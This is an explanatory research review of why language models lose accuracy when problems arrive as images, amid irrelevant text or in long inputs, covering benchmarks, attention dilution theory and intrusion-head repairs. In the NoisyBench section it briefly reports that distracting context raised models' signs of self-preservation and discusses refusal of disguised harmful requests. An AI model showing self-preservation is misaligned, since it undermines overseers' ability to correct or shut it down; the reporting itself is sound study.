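The result depends on which system transcribes the images. With PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the 6.8-point gap of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct splits into 3.1 points lost through transcription and 3.7 that remain. For InternVL3.5-8B, the split is 2.4 and 6.7. With Tesseract, an older OCR program, the same calculation would make working from the image look like by far the better choice. An outside system that reads better than the model can make a reading problem look like a reasoning problem, so for diagnosis the transcript should come from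 the model under test.

Liu and colleagues blame the gap mainly on poor perception, partly because the gap grows when the text is harder to read. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 with 9-point type and 9.2 with a font that imitates brush strokes. With large, clean type it lost almost nothing.

Another possible cause is length, since an image often takes up more tokens than the words it replaces. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TokenSwap* with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which both have successors. They put blank white images before the complete text of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score. The extra visual tokens and the presence of images therefore had little effect on accuracy.

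The main benchmark in *TokenSwap* replaces words with pictures of the things they name, such as a picture of playing cards for the word "cards". All 42 models did worse on it, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points. But this tests whether a model can recognise objects as well as use text in an image. When Hua and colleagues replaced the same words with images of the written words, seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 98.4% to 97.6%. The other two lost much more: LLaVA-OV-7B fell from 71.0% to 31.5%, and InternVL3-1B from 50.2% to 29.7%. For most models, putting a few words in image form does little harm if the rest of the question is text.

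### Poor perception or suppressed reasoning

On crisp text, the four models on MATH-500, and InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, produced transcripts that were better than their answers from the image. These models could extract everything they needed from the image, so poor perception is unlikely to be the main cause of their errors. It becomes a better explanation as the type gets smaller or less regular, and for weak models that struggle with even a few words in an image.

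Suppressed reasoning explains the largest gaps well. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on GSM8K because it mostly stopped writing out its steps on multi-step problems. Training it on the reasoning it had produced from text input restored its accuracy on image input. But Sun and colleagues say their evidence is not fully causal, because training may change more than answer length.

But models also lose accuracy when they write out their steps. The prompts in *Seeing Isn't Enough* required step-by-step reasoning, yet a loss of 5 to 13 points remained even after good transcription. Lau and colleagues report that further checks ruled out response length as the cause. In *VISTA-Bench*, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped InternVL3.5-8B considerably on two benchmarks but barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's scores. So overly brief reasoning from images explains only part of the problem.

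One experiment suggests that the problem lies in the vectors that carry the image into the language model. Lau and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to solve problems from images, then copied the trained model's vectors for each image into the original model. The original model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, close to the 75.5% it reached when given the problems as text. It could evidently reason well enough with better input. Its own vectors were good enough for transcription, but apparently not in the form its reasoning could use best, so the result doesn't fit a simple failure to recognise letters or a simple tendency to reason too little.

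A fourth run is the easiest way to narrow down why a model is failing. It keeps the same image and scoring but asks the model to write out the relevant lines and every step before it answers. If the gap closes, the model was answering too quickly. If the gap remains and the model's transcripts are good, solving from the transcripts is the better workaround, provided they preserve the layout.

### From crisp text to a bad photograph

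Almost all of these results come from text that a person could read easily. The four models tested on MATH-500 had transcription scores of 90 to 97%. A blurred photograph of a delivery note, by contrast, may lack information that reasoning can't restore.

The reasoning-access gap probably remains when the photograph is bad, but reading errors can become much larger than the gap. The clerk's company could check this by running the test on clean scans and on photographs of the same notes. Suppose it got the following results.

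| Input | Text | Transcript | Image | Lost through transcription | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 90% | 89% | 80% | 1 | 9 |
| Photograph | 90% | 68% | 62% | 22 | 6 |

On clean scans, solving from the transcript instead of the image would recover 9 of the 10 lost points. On photographs, the same change would recover only 6 of 28, so the company should first try to get better pictures.

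The remaining loss may also shrink or turn negative as the image gets worse. When transcribing, a model must choose one digit for every blurred shape, whereas a model that works from the image may still be able to use what is left of the stroke. It may also see which line a faint tick belongs to, a connection that a transcript can lose. Results on crisp text therefore do not show whether transcribing first will help with a particular kind of photograph.

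## How irrelevant text changes answers

Even if the assistant has the delivery note as correct digital text, the emails around it may lead to a wrong answer. To measure this, a tester keeps the note and the question fixed and changes only the other text in the context.

### Adding text without changing the answer

For the clerk's task, the tester could run each delivery note four times: alone, after documents on unrelated subjects, after a chat about something else, and after hard negatives such as older notes from the same supplier. The added text must not change the right answer. The tester could add "Last month's delivery was six items short", but not "Two of the missing items turned up this morning", because that would make "two" a correct answer.

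The added texts should also have the same length and position, or the test can't separate the effect of content from the effects of length and position. A fifth run with pseudo-words of the same total length would show how much harm meaningless text can do.

### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school math problems. They generated 58,052 variants from templates and tested 4,000 of them, mainly on code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. When the prompt included one example of step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the variants.

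In one problem, a bar of soap costs 8 dollars and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs 48 dollars. An irrelevant sentence added to the problem was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With a prompt to split the problem into smaller ones, the model used the 10 and answered 960 dollars. With the step-by-step prompt, it did not use the 10, but it failed to account for each bar lasting two months and answered 96 dollars. A distractor can therefore lead a model to use an irrelevant number or to make a mistake in an unrelated step.

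Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the problem's topic (63.1%, against 80.7% for off-topic sentences). Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem (68.3% against 76.6%) or a number similar in size to those in the problem (70.2% against 74.6%).

The total drop probably somewhat overstates the effect of irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems because at least one of their prompting methods had solved them, which raised the clean scores. Even a harmless change of wording might therefore have lowered the scores. The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences does not have this weakness.

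The model answered only 6 of the 100 problems correctly in every variant tested, though this measure becomes stricter with each added variant. The model could still solve the problems, since at least one of 20 randomly sampled answers was right in 99.7% of cases. Taking a majority vote over the 20 answers raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

### More distractors, harder problems

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controlled the number of distractors by building each problem from a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links are calculations. Nodes off the path to the solution became distractors, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus when the question is about something else. All six models tested did worse as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19% and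 GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%, though both models now have successors.

These scores count a solution as correct only if every equation in it is right. The share of right final answers stayed higher, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the fixed answer format the models learned from the prompt. Guessing may also contribute, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5 and a random guess among the five possible answers is right a fifth of the time.

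Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm when a problem has more steps. They describe the error rate as proportional to a power of the number of distractors, and for Grok-3-Beta the exponent is 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The five-step exponent does not fit the model's scores. It would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors, but the rate rose only from 57% to 81%.

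Each distractor also made the problem longer. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by fixing the number of statements and varying the share that are relevant. Its puzzles describe several people by attributes such as the colour of their socks, followed by 20 to 250 statements that change these attributes. The model must apply the statements in order and give one attribute of one person. A statement is relevant if it changes that person's attributes, and a distractor if it changes only other people's. The study covered 22 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all have successors.

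Most models did worst when 25 to 50% of the statements were relevant. GPT-5 scored 97% when few statements were relevant, 89% in the middle range and 91% when nearly all were. It may have done best with the most distractors because those puzzles also required the least work. In a puzzle of 100 statements, raising the relevant share from 5% to 95% cuts the distractors from 95 to 5 but raises the number of changes to follow from 5 to 95. The dip in the middle may therefore combine the effects of distraction and workload, although Kaiser and colleagues treat the share as a measure of distraction alone.

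A cleaner comparison would place 25 relevant statements in puzzles of 50, 100 and 250 statements, all of which the benchmark contains. The published averages suggest that the additional distractors would lower accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% on puzzles of 50 statements to 76% on those of 250, and at that length the share of relevant statements made little difference to most models. But about 9 of these 22 percentage points came from runs that reached the test's limit of 32,000 tokens for input and output together. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit on 268 of 350 puzzles with 250 statements, so its low score there results mostly from the limit.

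### Eleven datasets, four conditions

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) extended the test beyond mathematics and logic. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets covering answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, tool use, and alignment (here, whether answers show social bias or signs of self-preservation). Each question appears in four versions, one on its own and the others with random documents, unrelated chats between users and an assistant, or hard negatives.

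The hard negatives for the datasets that require retrieved documents came with the original benchmarks. For the reasoning and alignment questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long documents that resemble the question but should not affect its answer. A language model then checked that each document neither changed the right answer nor gave it away, and the researchers discarded 2.7% of the questions. Any faulty document that passed this check would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues checked their added sentences by hand.

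The table shows how each model's average score changed from the clean condition. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence. The last column uses the ordinary mean of the same scores (our calculation).

| Model | Clean average | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Hard negatives, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% | −29% |
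| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% | −25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% | −36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% | −36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% | −45% |

Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released newer models. In a separate test of six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally lost less accuracy, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models lost almost the same amount.

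The averages combine results that vary widely by model and dataset. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. It lost only 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1-0528 showed the opposite pattern, losing 7 points on MultihopRAG, 13 on MuSiQue, and 35 on AIME.

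Lee and colleagues also claim that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned. They cite drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but their own results table lists the lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat 84.0 and 85.0. Other results support the claim better. On questions about self-preservation, random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b from 84.7 to 49.5.

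Unrelated text sometimes improved a model's behaviour. Adding random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38% to 49% on harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Its refusal rate on harmless requests did not rise.

### Where the 80% drop comes from

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, and the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Lost in the Noise: How Test-Time Reasoning Fails with Contextual Distractors*, repeats the figure. It belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model with the lowest clean average of the seven. For *n* scores, the harmonic mean is

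harmonic mean = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can determine the harmonic mean almost alone. For example, scores of 80 and 2 have an ordinary mean of 41 but a harmonic mean of 3.9.

With hard negatives, the 8B model scored 0.8 on the retail part of TauBench, which tests how well a model handles customer requests using tools. This score accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. By our arithmetic, the published drop would have been 68% if the score had been 1.8, and 51% without this dataset. The ordinary mean of all 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. That is still a large loss, but it is close to the 36% loss for the two Qwen models, whereas the published figure makes the 8B model look like an outlier.

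### Longer reasoning, lower accuracy

Distractors that resemble the question also make a model write more. Lee and colleagues sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the distractor was in meaning to the question. Accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose from the least to the most similar group. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output. The researchers infer that models use tokens to check whether text that looks relevant is useful. If so, the assistant would reason more when given an old delivery note than when given a lunch menu of the same length.

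The five groups pool random documents, chats and hard negatives, so the most similar group is probably mostly hard negatives. Besides similarity, other differences between these kinds of text could then contribute to the trend.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared accuracy across the groups. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and model tested. Without distractors, they were more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail part of TauBench. Question difficulty cannot explain this difference, since each question contributes both short and long answers. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the result does not show that limiting a model's reasoning would prevent the errors. The models' next-token probabilities also became more spread out as the number of hard negatives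 rose from zero to ten, which fits growing confusion.

### Agents that use tools

Lee and colleagues repeated the benchmark after turning their reasoning models into agents, which work in several steps and can call tools such as search or a calculator. The agents did better than the same models alone on clean inputs, but worse with each of the three kinds of distractor.

Lee and colleagues suggest several explanations. An agent may treat whatever is in its context as reliable evidence. A wrong idea from an early step also becomes input for later steps, and a search based on it brings in more irrelevant text. In the clerk's case, the agent might take last month's delivery number from the thread, search the mailbox for it and find three more emails about the wrong delivery. They did not test these explanations separately, so their experiment does not show which matters most.

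### Why pseudo-words hardly change the average

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words never changed GPT-5.4's average by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most of NoisyBench's distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, so length is unlikely to explain why the benchmark's losses are so much larger.

The averaging method explains part of the difference. With an ordinary mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 percentage points with random documents, 13 with random chat and 23 with hard negatives (our arithmetic). The scoring of individual questions also differs. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated the chance that one answer is right. In NoisyBench, TauBench scores give the chance that all of a set number of attempts succeed, while many other datasets require only one success among several attempts. Suppose distractors lower a model's chance of success on a task from 90%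 to 70%. The chance of four successes in a row then falls from 66% to 24%, while the chance of at least one success in eight stays above 99%. Readers cannot correct for these effects from the table.

The most direct evidence concerns the type of distractor, because Lee and colleagues tested three types on the same models and questions. The types differed in length, with chats usually the longest, but in a further test the researchers mixed types while keeping the total length constant. Every mixture did more harm than any single type, and mixtures with hard negatives did the most, so content matters apart from length.

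A likely reason is that pseudo-words do not favour any particular wrong answer, so the gains and losses they cause largely cancel out. A hard negative contains specific facts and numbers that a model can mistake for evidence, so it lowers accuracy on many questions. But related text does not always do harm. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B continued the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top choices included "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that the main language in Russia is Russian came before the prompt, its top choices were words such as "Spanish".

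The harm from irrelevant text also depends on the task, as results for gpt-oss-120b show. On GPQA-Diamond, the only dataset on which both studies tested the same model, it lost about the same with pseudo-words (2.1 points) as with random documents (2.9). It lost 5.0 with hard negatives and 12.3 with random chat, so hard negatives are not always the most harmful type. Across all 11 datasets, random documents lowered the model's score by about 10 points (our arithmetic), with drops of 11 on MuSiQue and 35 on the self-preservation questions. On MuSiQue the model has to find its evidence in supplied documents, and a random document competes with them, whereas a GPQA question needs no outside text. Neither study put pseudo-words before the document or tool-use tasks, so they don't show whether those tasks are fragile even when the added text has no content.

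The near-zero average change with pseudo-words probably has little to do with the model's generation, since the older GPT-4.1's average was as steady as GPT-5.5's. NoisyBench can't be used to tell whether newer models also withstand hard negatives better, because it doesn't include any newer models.

The experiments also differed in reasoning effort, but that difference should have narrowed the gap. The pseudo-word experiment used little or no reasoning, while Lee and colleagues set the effort to high for every model that allowed it. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 steadier with pseudo-words, but that benefit may not carry over to distractors that resemble the question.

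A single experiment could separate most of these causes. It would test one current model on the same delivery notes, preceded by pseudo-words, canteen notices, unrelated chats or older delivery notes of equal length, and report the mean score of single answers. If only the older notes lowered the score, their resemblance to the question would be the likely cause. If the pseudo-words lowered it just as much, the presence of extra text would matter more than its content.

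## How irrelevant text acts inside the network

Additional text can weaken an answer by its mere presence, because the weights of an attention head sum to one. Suppose the token that the head needs has a score 5 points above each of *n* competing tokens. Its weight is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*)

This is 0.60 with 100 competitors but only 0.015 with 10,000. Researchers call the effect dilution or dispersion.

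### What the dilution theorems prove

The token would need a lead of 9.6 points, up from 5, to keep a weight of 0.60 against 10,000 competitors. Each time the number of equal competitors doubles, the lead must grow by another 0.69 points. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee a fixed weight in the worst case.

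Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that an ordinary head cannot keep up forever. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a context of *n* tokens, then

weight of any token ≤ e^δ / *n*

Because a model has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, its attention scores stay within fixed limits however long the text is. The attention weight on every token must therefore approach zero as the text grows. This result applies to softmax heads that can draw on the whole context, but not to heads restricted to a window of nearby tokens.

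The researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the item with the largest value among up to 16 and name which of ten classes it belonged to. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is barely better than guessing. Dilution may not be the only cause, because the values were random numbers between 0 and 1. The two largest of 16,384 such numbers are on average almost a thousand times closer together than the two largest of 16, and so harder to tell apart.

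### How trained heads partly escape

The calculation at the start assumes that all competitors have the same score, but a trained head can give unrelated text much lower scores. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives a more general form:

weight of the needed token = 1 / (1 + *n* × *r*)

Here *r* is the average of e^(−lead) over the competitors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 competing tokens are 5 points behind and the other 9,900 are 15 points behind. The needed token then keeps a weight of 0.60, the same as if only the 100 close competitors existed. So for the clerk's question, an old delivery note could take far more weight from the right lines than a long email about the canteen would.

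The theorem's limit can also take effect only at context lengths beyond any in real use. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in two older Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on about 4,000 tokens of code, and it averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across heads. A head with a spread of 5.8 can give any one token at most about 4% of its weight in an 8,000-token context. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a head with that spread could still give one token over 99%. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026), which proves a similar theorem for a different kind of attention, notes that its bound becomes informative only for very long contexts.

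A small attention weight on a relevant token does not always spoil the output. The output also depends on the value vectors, and those of irrelevant tokens may be small or cancel out. An early head can also move an amount to a nearby position, where a later head picks it up.

The learned term that GPT-OSS adds to the denominator does not help the needed token, though, because a larger denominator lowers every weight.

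Bansal and colleagues tested for dilution in now-superseded Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to find a faulty line in a code repository or a wrong entry in a bank log. As the surrounding material grew, both accuracy and the attention on the relevant tokens fell sharply. The researchers then trained only the matrices that compute the queries, for a few steps on the input text. This largely preserved the attention on the relevant tokens and improved accuracy, which supports dilution as a cause. However, a longer bank log also has more entries to check, and the training may have helped in other ways. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists crowding in the softmax as one of three limits on usable context, along with too little training on distant positions and weaknesses in how models encode position.

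### Three unrelated words

Dilution requires many competing tokens, but even a three-word sentence can weaken a correct answer. Kukreja and colleagues measured this with logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. The table shows how much the logit of "Berlin" changes when text is placed before "The capital of Germany is".

| Class of context | Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
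|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich. If the other logits stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would divide the odds of "Berlin" against any other token by ten.

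Irrelevant text often lowers the other logits along with the right answer's. Across the factual questions, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, but its lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer shrank by only 0.28. With irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens, the logit fell by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's logit by 0.52. The losses are on the high side because the researchers chose the most harmful sentence for each question. Sentences chosen at random produced the same pattern inside the network.

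The other models were Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. All five are base models, and the newest dates from 2024.

### From "Computers" to the answer position

Each token position has a vector, and every layer adds to it. The additions come from the attention heads and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, here the word "is".

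The feed-forward networks add information associated with the country at "Germany", which Kukreja and colleagues call enrichment. They measured it by checking whether the additions pointed more towards words linked to the subject than towards words linked to another subject. An irrelevant sentence in front left this measure almost unchanged, so a loss of information about Germany does not explain why "Berlin" lost support. Enrichment also happens at "Computers", which is irrelevant to the question.

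Copying heads then carry the content of such words to the last position. When the researchers kept a head's attention weights fixed and replaced one word's value vector with another's, the head's output shifted towards the new word. Many copying heads respond to repeated patterns, promoting "B" when "A" appears again after an earlier "A B". When the researchers removed the matching "A", the heads still promoted "B" at 7 to 26% of the original strength, so they can copy a word without a repeated pattern. Some heads copy several words of a sentence at once.

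Other heads, in the middle layers, attend strongly to an answer when the context contains one. Unrelated text received about 1% of their attention, whereas a correct answer in a matching sentence received 19 to 27%. A wrong answer of the right type, such as "Madrid", also received a lot of attention, even when the sentence around it was not about capitals. If the same holds for numbers, an amount in an old email could receive more attention from these heads than a sentence about the canteen.

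### Why blocking the middle layers barely helps

It is not obvious why "Berlin" loses support if the answer-seeking heads ignore the sentence about computers. Kukreja and colleagues tested two interventions on all the attention heads in the middle third of each network. The first stopped these heads from using the irrelevant text when computing their output at the last position, which raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17.

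The second intervention left the irrelevant text accessible but replaced the heads' output at the last position with their output from a run without that text. In every model except Qwen2.5-7B, this restored 41 to 90% of the lost logit.

The difference suggests that the irrelevant text had already changed other vectors that these heads use. Earlier layers may have added some of its content to the last position. The question's words come after the irrelevant text, so their vectors can change too. Blocking direct access in the middle layers leaves these changes in place, while replacing the output removes their effect on the heads.

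Copying alone probably doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers blocked eight copying heads from the irrelevant text, the right answer's logit changed by at most about 0.1.

Replacing the middle layers' output is not a usable defence, because it needs a second run without the irrelevant text. It also reduces the benefit of useful text. In the same four models, it removed 45 to 87% of the gain from a sentence that contained the answer.

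### Intrusion heads

To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head by how much attention it gave to the irrelevant text and how much its support for the right answer fell:

intrusion score = average of [attention to the irrelevant text × max(0, support without it − support with it)]

A head's support is how much its output directly raises the logit of the right answer. Each head is scored by multiplying the share of its attention that goes to the irrelevant text by its loss of support. Suppose a head gives the irrelevant text 20% of its attention, and its support for the right answer, "Berlin", falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Its score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A head with the same loss but no attention to the irrelevant text scores zero. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

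A high score shows only that the attention and the loss occur together. To test for a causal effect, the researchers replaced the output of the twenty highest-scoring heads with their output from a clean run. With long irrelevant paragraphs, this restored 23 to 32% of the lost logit in four models and 74% in Qwen2.5-7B, which had lost little. Doing the same with twenty random heads restored less than 4%. The intrusion heads therefore contribute to the loss, but in most models much of it remained after the replacement.

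The researchers then split each head's output by source. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but hardly changed the support for "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads contributed less from the question and the last position. The paper therefore does not describe the sentence about computers as a signal against "Berlin".

Diluted attention in these heads explains part of the drop in some models. In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant text took 25% of their attention, including 9 percentage points from the words that state the relation, such as "capital". In Llama-3.1-8B, it took 9%, nearly all from the start-of-text marker. Reduced attention to the question therefore can't explain much of Llama's drop. Changes in the vectors that the heads use are a more likely cause.

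### Are these the heads that repeat words from the context?

*Llama See, Llama Do* showed that models raise the logit of any token that has appeared in the context, even a random one, an effect it calls contextual entrainment. For questions about capitals, a search found 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads that together produced much of the effect. Adding a distracting sentence moved the wrong word's average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads switched off, it ranked 1,290th. The right answer stayed in first place throughout, so a distracting word can become more likely without making the answer wrong.

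None of these 36 heads is among Llama's top twenty intrusion heads, which Kukreja and colleagues take as a sign that the two groups differ. This is weak evidence, because two random groups of these sizes would have no head in common about half the time. The heads' location is better evidence, since seventeen of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

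### Restoring the clean state or masking ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues tested two repairs on four tasks with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The first replaced the whole vector at the last position, near the end of the network, with its counterpart from a clean run. The second, called masking, stopped about ten intrusion heads from drawing on the context when computing their output at the last position. This set excluded heads that retrieve useful evidence. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors each repair recovered.

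| Task | Added material | Clean state restored | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC | One irrelevant sentence in a maths problem | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs without evidence | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of other medical papers | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
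| Average | | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

The 97.6% recovery is weak evidence about where the damage began, because the researchers inserted the clean vector with only two layers left, when the model had almost finished computing the next token. Inserting the clean state that late is close to inserting the clean answer. The high recovery does show that the damage had reached the last position by then. The repair also needs a clean run for every token the model writes, so anyone able to use it could give the model the clean input instead.

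Masking a head's attention to irrelevant text does not require a separate run without that text. If the head gave the text 20% of its attention, the mask removes that part of its output and makes the rest 1.25 times as large, because the remaining attention weights must again sum to one. Eight additional paragraphs lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. Masking twenty heads recovered less accuracy on average, probably because some of them also retrieve useful evidence.

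The average recovery of 57% is somewhat uncertain because the paper's appendix, which compares all three repairs on the same conditions, lists a recovery of 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%. Using that figure lowers the overall average to 52%. Masking also has no effect in some cases and lowers accuracy in others. With four additional paragraphs instead of eight, masking left Llama's HotpotQA accuracy unchanged at 44%. On PubMedQA, one irrelevant abstract had raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and masking lowered it to 57%.

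Someone has to specify which part of the context to block, because the mask cannot identify irrelevant text by itself. When a factual-question prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and the answer, masking the whole context for twenty intrusion heads lowered the right answer's probability in three of the five models. In the clerk's case, software would have to mark the emails for blocking and leave the delivery note accessible.

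### How far the account reaches

The results on short factual questions may not explain why masking works on the longer tasks. Masking Llama's ten heads raised the right answer's logit by only 0.01 to 0.02 there, although irrelevant text had lowered it by well over 1. Yet the same kind of mask recovered 29 percentage points on HotpotQA. The ten heads are nearly the same for every task within a model, so they probably have a general role. But on HotpotQA they may do more harm through text that resembles evidence than through the effect measured with sentences about computers.

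The effects of length also differ. With the short questions, the loss of support levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, in tests of up to 300, but GPT-5.4's worst-tail loss from pseudo-words kept growing up to 10,000 tokens. Dilution or another effect of length may become the main cause in longer contexts, which Kukreja and colleagues did not test.

Results for larger models cover only the clean-state repair. It raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the first token of maths answers from 40.8% to 65.6%, above the 57.8% the model reached without distractors. A repair that only undid the damage should not do better than the clean input. The researchers tried several layers for the larger models, and picking the best one may have inflated the result.

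Most people use models trained further as assistants, and this training changes which attention heads matter. Head rankings are similar in Llama-3.1-8B and its assistant version, but only about 13 of the top 20 heads are the same. An operator would therefore have to find the heads again for each model, which requires access to its internal computations. Users of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 don't have that access.

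The experiments used only text, so they do not explain why a model misreads a photograph or reasons worse from an image. They also do not explain failures in long reasoning. The analysis of individual heads covers only the next token after a short prompt. Masking also improved step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, but these are shorter than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may write before it answers.

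## How long inputs weaken later reasoning

Most distractors add misleading content and make the input longer, so to measure the effect of length alone, a tester keeps the question and its evidence fixed and adds filler with as little content as possible. The tester also has to check that the model can still find the evidence. For example, a model that overlooks a delivery note fails for a different reason from one that finds all 20 lines but adds up the wrong ones.

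### Perfect recitation, wrong answer

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made both checks in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, plus a task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

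Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, about as many as from short ones, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. On the addition task, most of the drop in accuracy had occurred by about 7,000 tokens. At that length, accuracy was 59 points below its 96% baseline, while perfect recitations had fallen by only 8 points.

The paper reports losses of 13.9 to 85%. That range can't apply to all five models tested, because some of the larger ones lost nothing on some tasks. A model that reproduces the evidence perfectly may still misread it while solving the problem, as with transcripts of images.

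In a further experiment, Mistral-7B first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from its recitation in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of input, this raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. So the model could extract what it needed from the long input, but often failed to solve the problem while that input was still in the prompt.

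### White space and masked filler

Essays have content of their own, so Du and colleagues replaced them with white space. With 30,000 tokens of it, both open models still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 on the addition task. In one example, a model had to find *x*₃ from *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it listed all three conditions and derived *x*₂ = 100, but then wrote that *x*₂ was unknown.

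The three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, mostly lost less accuracy than the two open models. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on the addition task, while Gemini gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The exception was Claude, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably unusable. All five models now have successors.

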